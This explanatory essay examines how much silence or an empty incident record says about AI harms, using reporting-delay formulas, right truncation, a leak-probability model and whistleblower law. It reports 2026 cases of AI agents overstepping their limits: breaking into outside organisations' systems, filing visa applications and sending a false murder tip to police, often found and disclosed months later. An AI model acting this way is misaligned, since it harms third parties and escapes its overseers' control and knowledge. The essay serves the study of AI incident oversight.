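| A self-driving car kills a pedestrian in an American city | 0.98 | 98% | nearly 100% |
| An American lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented | 0.1 | 10% | nearly 100% |
| An AI agent deletes a company's files | 0.01 | 1% | 63% |
| A scoring program abroad wrongly refuses someone a loan | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% |

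An empty database is strong evidence that no pedestrian has been killed, because a death leaves a body and a police report, and the company must tell a regulator. It is good evidence that the lawyers' mistakes aren't common, though it can't show that none has happened. It is weak evidence about deleted files, and a single company could make it almost useless by requiring all its customers to keep quiet. It is no evidence about the loans, since the database could be empty even if there had been a hundred of them.

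An empty record is also no evidence against harms that don't happen as separate events, such as a slow loss of trust in the news. Failed attacks are another gap, because attackers won't announce them and targets may never notice them. Mengesha and colleagues tried to judge whether AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful, and concluded that they couldn't tell from the data. They recommend saying so in such cases, because people tend to read missing data as a lack of harm.

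The absence of injuries from a hazard is stronger evidence of safety the more often people have used the system in conditions where it could fail. A million crash-free trips by self-driving cars in dry weather are little evidence of how the cars would behave on ice, and a chatbot that went on sale last week has had little time to cause incidents, whatever its flaws. The company that runs the chatbot often doesn't have to wait for incidents, because it can search its logs for dangerous answers that happened to do no harm. Outsiders learned how many ChatGPT users show signs of planning suicide only because OpenAI decided to count them and publish the figure.

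## How long a fact can stay unreported

On 18 July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to try out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for public tips. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that Anthropic itself only came across the submission on 28 September, more than ten weeks after its model sent it.

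Suppose a man in Philadelphia said in August that if an AI had lied to the city's police, he would have heard about it by now. He would have been right to expect the news eventually, but not by August.

### Coverage that grows with time

The coverage probability *c* usually grows as time passes. If a person sees every report that appears, then *t* days after an event:

*c*(*t*) = *R* × *F*(*t*)

*R* is the share of facts of this kind that anyone ever reports. *F*(*t*) is the share of those reported facts with a reporting delay of at most *t* days, where the delay is the time between the event and the first report that the person could have seen. As *t* grows, *F*(*t*) approaches 1 and *c* approaches *R*.

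For example, suppose newspapers eventually report 98% of football transfers, nine in ten of them within two days. Then *c* is 0.88 after two days and nearly 0.98 after a month. Now suppose they eventually report 30% of prison beatings, half of them within a year, usually because an inmate has gone to court. Then *c* is 0.15 after a year and never rises above 0.3.

The formula requires the date of the event, and many claims don't give one. For example, someone might claim that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) has broken into a bank's computers in the past year. If such news always took 90 days to come out, silence would be evidence only about the first nine months, because a later break-in wouldn't have been reported yet. If a break-in was equally likely on any day, *c* would be about three quarters of *R*.

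### Seven cases from 2026

Several AI companies had to admit in 2026 that their agents had done things on other organisations' computers without permission. The table gives the dates and the delay in each case from the first event until the public could have known.

| Case | When it happened | Who knew, and when | Who made it public | Days until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, at the time | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 |
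| An OpenAI agent gets into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, about a month before it told the government on 10 September | In the press by 23 September | 97 at most |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 24 July; it told those affected from 27 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 91–120 |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, September | 213 or more |
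| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | May | Google, nearly two months before the public | Google, in September, when a newspaper asked | 93–152 |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, late September; it told officials on 8 October | The State Department, 9 October | 131–161 |
| An Anthropic model sends the false murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September; police, 7 October | The police and Anthropic, 9 October | 83 |

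On 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began, five of the seven cases had started and none was public. The oldest had begun more than five months earlier. Someone who followed AI news closely could have said that day, with some confidence, that he would have heard if agents were getting into other people's systems.

The Hugging Face break-in came out quickly because the victim noticed. Buie-Moltz recounts in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity itself. The break-in took five days to become public, and it took ten for OpenAI to disclose, on 21 July, that its models were responsible.

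A break-in can go unreported because the victim doesn't know about it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations the company had managed to reach had detected anything.

The dates of the visa applications are slightly uncertain. PJ Media dates the 19 later applications to August 2025, but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives August 2026, and Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes them as following the one in May. PJ Media's year is probably an error, but if it were right, the delay would have been over a year.

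### Not knowing and not telling

For most of Anthropic's delay, nobody is known to have been aware of the incidents. The company found the three break-ins 85 to 114 days after the earliest one and disclosed them publicly six days later. It took 72 days to find out about the murder tip and another nine to tell the police, and the news became public two days after that. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable" and blamed the company for both finding and reporting the tip late.

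OpenAI and Google knew for longer. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing its first findings before it finished its investigation. Google told the public about Gemini only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The difference matters to someone who relies on silence because different things shorten each part of the delay. A legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident, as California's does, can speed up reporting once the company knows about the incident, but it can't help if nobody has looked for one.

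Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, because of what had happened at another company. All four of its cases in the table came from that review or its extensions. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed its attackers, Anthropic might have searched its own records much later, and the delays in the table would be longer. Companies that haven't searched their records will have nothing to report, even if their agents have done similar things.

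### What two months of silence was worth

Only one of the seven cases became public within 60 days, so *F*(60) is roughly 1/7, or 0.14. Suppose for now that every such case eventually becomes public, so *R* is 1. A reader who thought it 10% likely that a particular company's agents had broken into something two months ago, and who had heard nothing since, should have lowered that estimate to about 8.7%. Six of the seven cases became public within six months, so six months of silence would have lowered the estimate from 10% to about 1.6%.

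The list has only seven cases, and four come from one company. If the true share disclosed within 60 days were as high as 40%, a list of seven would still contain at most one quick disclosure about 16% of the time. Even then, two months of silence would be weak evidence, lowering the reader's 10% only to about 6%. Counting the August visa applications separately might add a second quick case, since they came out after somewhere between 39 and 69 days, but it would make little difference to the answer.

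It would matter more if *R* were below 1. If half of such cases never come out, six months of silence lowers a 10% probability only to 6%, and another ten years would not lower it below about 5%.

*F* isn't fixed either. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, though PJ Media notes that its statement named no penalty for those that don't. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide problems for fear of being punished for reporting them. A harsh rule could therefore raise *F* but lower *R*. Suppose companies now report 80% of their incidents eventually but only 14% of those within two months. If a new rule made them report only half, but almost at once, *c* after two months would rise from 0.11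 to about 0.5. After several years it would still be about 0.5, compared with 0.8 without the rule. Silence would then be better evidence that a company had no incident last month, but worse evidence that it had never had a serious one.

### The cases that have not come out

The delays in the table's "days until public" column look shorter than they are, because a case enters the data only if it has become public by the day someone makes the list. Recent cases with long delays are therefore missing. Statisticians call this right truncation.

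Suppose two break-ins happen on the first of every month, and one always becomes public after one month and the other after ten. A list made on 1 December of all the break-ins since January that have become public would include eleven quick ones, from January to November, but only two slow ones, from January and February. Judging by the list, 85% of break-ins become public within a month and the average delay is about 2.4 months. The true figures are 50% and 5.5 months.

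In the 1980s, epidemiologists tried to work out how long AIDS takes to develop by studying patients infected through blood transfusions. They could identify only those who had already fallen ill. People infected recently who would stay well for ten years weren't in the data, so a simple average made AIDS seem to develop faster than it did.

One remedy is to leave out recent events, because any that are already public must have had short delays. At the end of November 2026, four of the seven cases were about six months old or more: the January break-in, the first of Anthropic's three, Google's, and the visa application in May. None of them came out within 60 days, so *F*(60) is zero out of four for the older cases, compared with one out of seven for all seven cases. That difference is in the direction one would expect if truncation made delays in the full table look too short. If a break-in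 from August 2026 took as long to come out as the January one, it would not be public before March 2027.

Leaving out recent cases doesn't help with *R*, because no list includes facts that nobody ever reports. Somebody has to search for them, as with abuses in prisons. Anthropic's own search is the nearest thing to that so far. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and missed the January break-in, because it left out some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out. This search found all four break-ins again and no others as serious.

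Finding four out of four is useful evidence about how good the search was. A search that missed half of all such break-ins would find all four only about 6% of the time, but one that missed a fifth would find all four 41% of the time, so Anthropic can't yet rule out a miss rate that high. The evidence is a little weaker still because the people who designed the search already knew what the four looked like. Anthropic can also search only its own records. According to *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article that relays the *Washington Post*, the company did not say in October how many lesser incidents it had found.

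### "Somebody would have leaked it"

People who rely on silence about a company often add that it has thousands of employees, and that one of them would have talked. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on this thought in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). His formula for the chance that a secret comes out within *t* years is:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

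*N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the chance that a particular one of them gives it away in a given year. As with the silent experts, the chance that at least one of them talks within a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this chance as a yearly rate, and the exponential converts the rate into a chance over *t* years.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. PRISM, the American programme for collecting internet data that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, had about 30,000 insiders over six years by Grimes's count. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated long after there was a cure, had 6,700 over 25 years. The FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence had 500 over six years. If each secret had an even chance of coming out by the time it did, *p* is about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee,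 and 245 in a million for the FBI.

Grimes used the lowest figure, the one most favorable to conspirators, and still found that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would have had a 95% chance of exposure within four years. Secrets shared by fewer people last much longer. The table shows the chance of exposure under his formula.

| People who know | *p* = 4 in a million, 1 year | *p* = 4 in a million, 10 years | *p* = 245 in a million, 1 year | *p* = 245 in a million, 10 years |
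|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 20% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 97% | 63% | nearly 100% |

If a hundred people know something, the chance that one of them exposes it within two months is under half of 1%, even at the higher rate. "Somebody would have leaked it" is therefore a good reply to the theory that the moon landings were faked, but a very poor one to the suggestion that a company is keeping quiet about something that happened two months ago.

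Grimes could study only conspiracies that had failed, so his estimate of *p* leaves out secrets that were never exposed. This is right truncation again, and it makes *p* too high. But he also counted roughly the whole staff of the National Security Agency as insiders to PRISM, and most of them surely knew nothing about it, which makes *p* too low. If only 300 knew, *p* would be a hundred times higher, at about 400 in a million. Nobody knows which error is larger.

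The formula also never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know the secret, because the yearly chance it uses can't exceed 1. Multiplying together each person's chance of staying quiet each year and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*), avoids this limit. With 100,000 insiders and the low rate, it gives 34% for the first year instead of 29%. For small groups, the two formulas give nearly the same results.

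Grimes also treats everyone as equally likely to talk, whatever the others do. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, at its peak, and the British public didn't learn what they had done until 1974. The formula gives the secret about a 35% chance of lasting the 29 years from the end of the war at the low rate, and essentially no chance at the FBI's rate. The codebreakers had signed the Official Secrets Act, and many thought that talking would be a betrayal. An employee of a software company might feel differently, so one value of *p* can't fit both.

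Even when a fact leaks, it may not reach the person who is relying on silence. Spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, told Moscow about it before American newspaper readers had heard of it. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, complained to his superiors about the Tuskegee study in 1966. The public heard about it in 1972, after he told a journalist.

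Nobody has measured *p* for AI companies. Their staff change jobs often and many talk to reporters, so it may be far higher than for codebreakers. If *p* were 1% a year, a secret known to 100 people would have about a 15% chance of getting out within two months, and one known to 1,000 people about an 81% chance. But *N* counts only the people who know the secret. In Anthropic's account, neither the company nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, knew before late July that the test machines could reach the internet. If that is so, *N* was zero for the three months after the first of those break-ins, and nobody could have leaked it, whatever the value of *p*. Some members of Congress aren't satisfied with this account. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar asks again whether anyone at either firm had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and says Anthropic's first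 reply did not address the question.

Leaks don't seem to have revealed many AI incidents in 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists the sources from which the public learned of recent incidents: independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had broken into, and government evaluators. The evaluators include Britain's AI Security Institute, which on 4 August reported an incident from its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The list doesn't include employees acting alone, though an insider may have tipped off the *Journal* about Gemini.

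### What AI staff may say

AI companies have sometimes paid people to stay silent. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he no longer trusted the company to handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected it to cost him about $1.7 million.

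Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the agreement. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to drop such agreements and to let staff warn the public when internal complaints had no effect.

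Before Piper's article, outsiders had no way of knowing that former OpenAI staff had signed away the right to criticize the company, because the agreement covered its own existence. An outsider might therefore have reasoned that if OpenAI were careless, some of the people who had left would have said so. He was in much the same position as Victoria's twin in the censored city, whose papers looked like any others. For former staff who had signed, *c* was much lower than he had any reason to think, so their silence should have counted for little.

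California now forbids developers of the largest models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to prevent such reports. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not cover a salesman who hears about a break-in. Covered staff may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can investigate. The biggest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But the danger has to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, and none of the cases in the table comes close. An older California law protects employees generally when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but it also covers only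 reports to officials or managers, not to newspapers.

There is less legal protection at the federal level. A company can't lawfully stop anyone from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, about a possible breach of securities law. Former OpenAI employees relied on that rule when they complained to the commission in 2024 about their agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect people who report AI dangers in any state. CNA reported that, as of September 2026, AI companies had no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models that had not yet caused concrete harm. An employee who reveals such behaviour may therefore be revealing something her employer was free to keep secret.

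In the European Union, the general law on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office runs a website where people can report them anonymously. The law can also protect someone who goes to the press, but usually only if she has first told the authorities and they have failed to act. They have up to three months to respond, or six in complicated cases. She may go public sooner if the danger to the public is imminent or if she has reason to fear retaliation. Otherwise, an engineer who learns of a break-in and follows the rules may wait months before calling a journalist, and readers can't treat her silence during that time as a sign that nothing happened.
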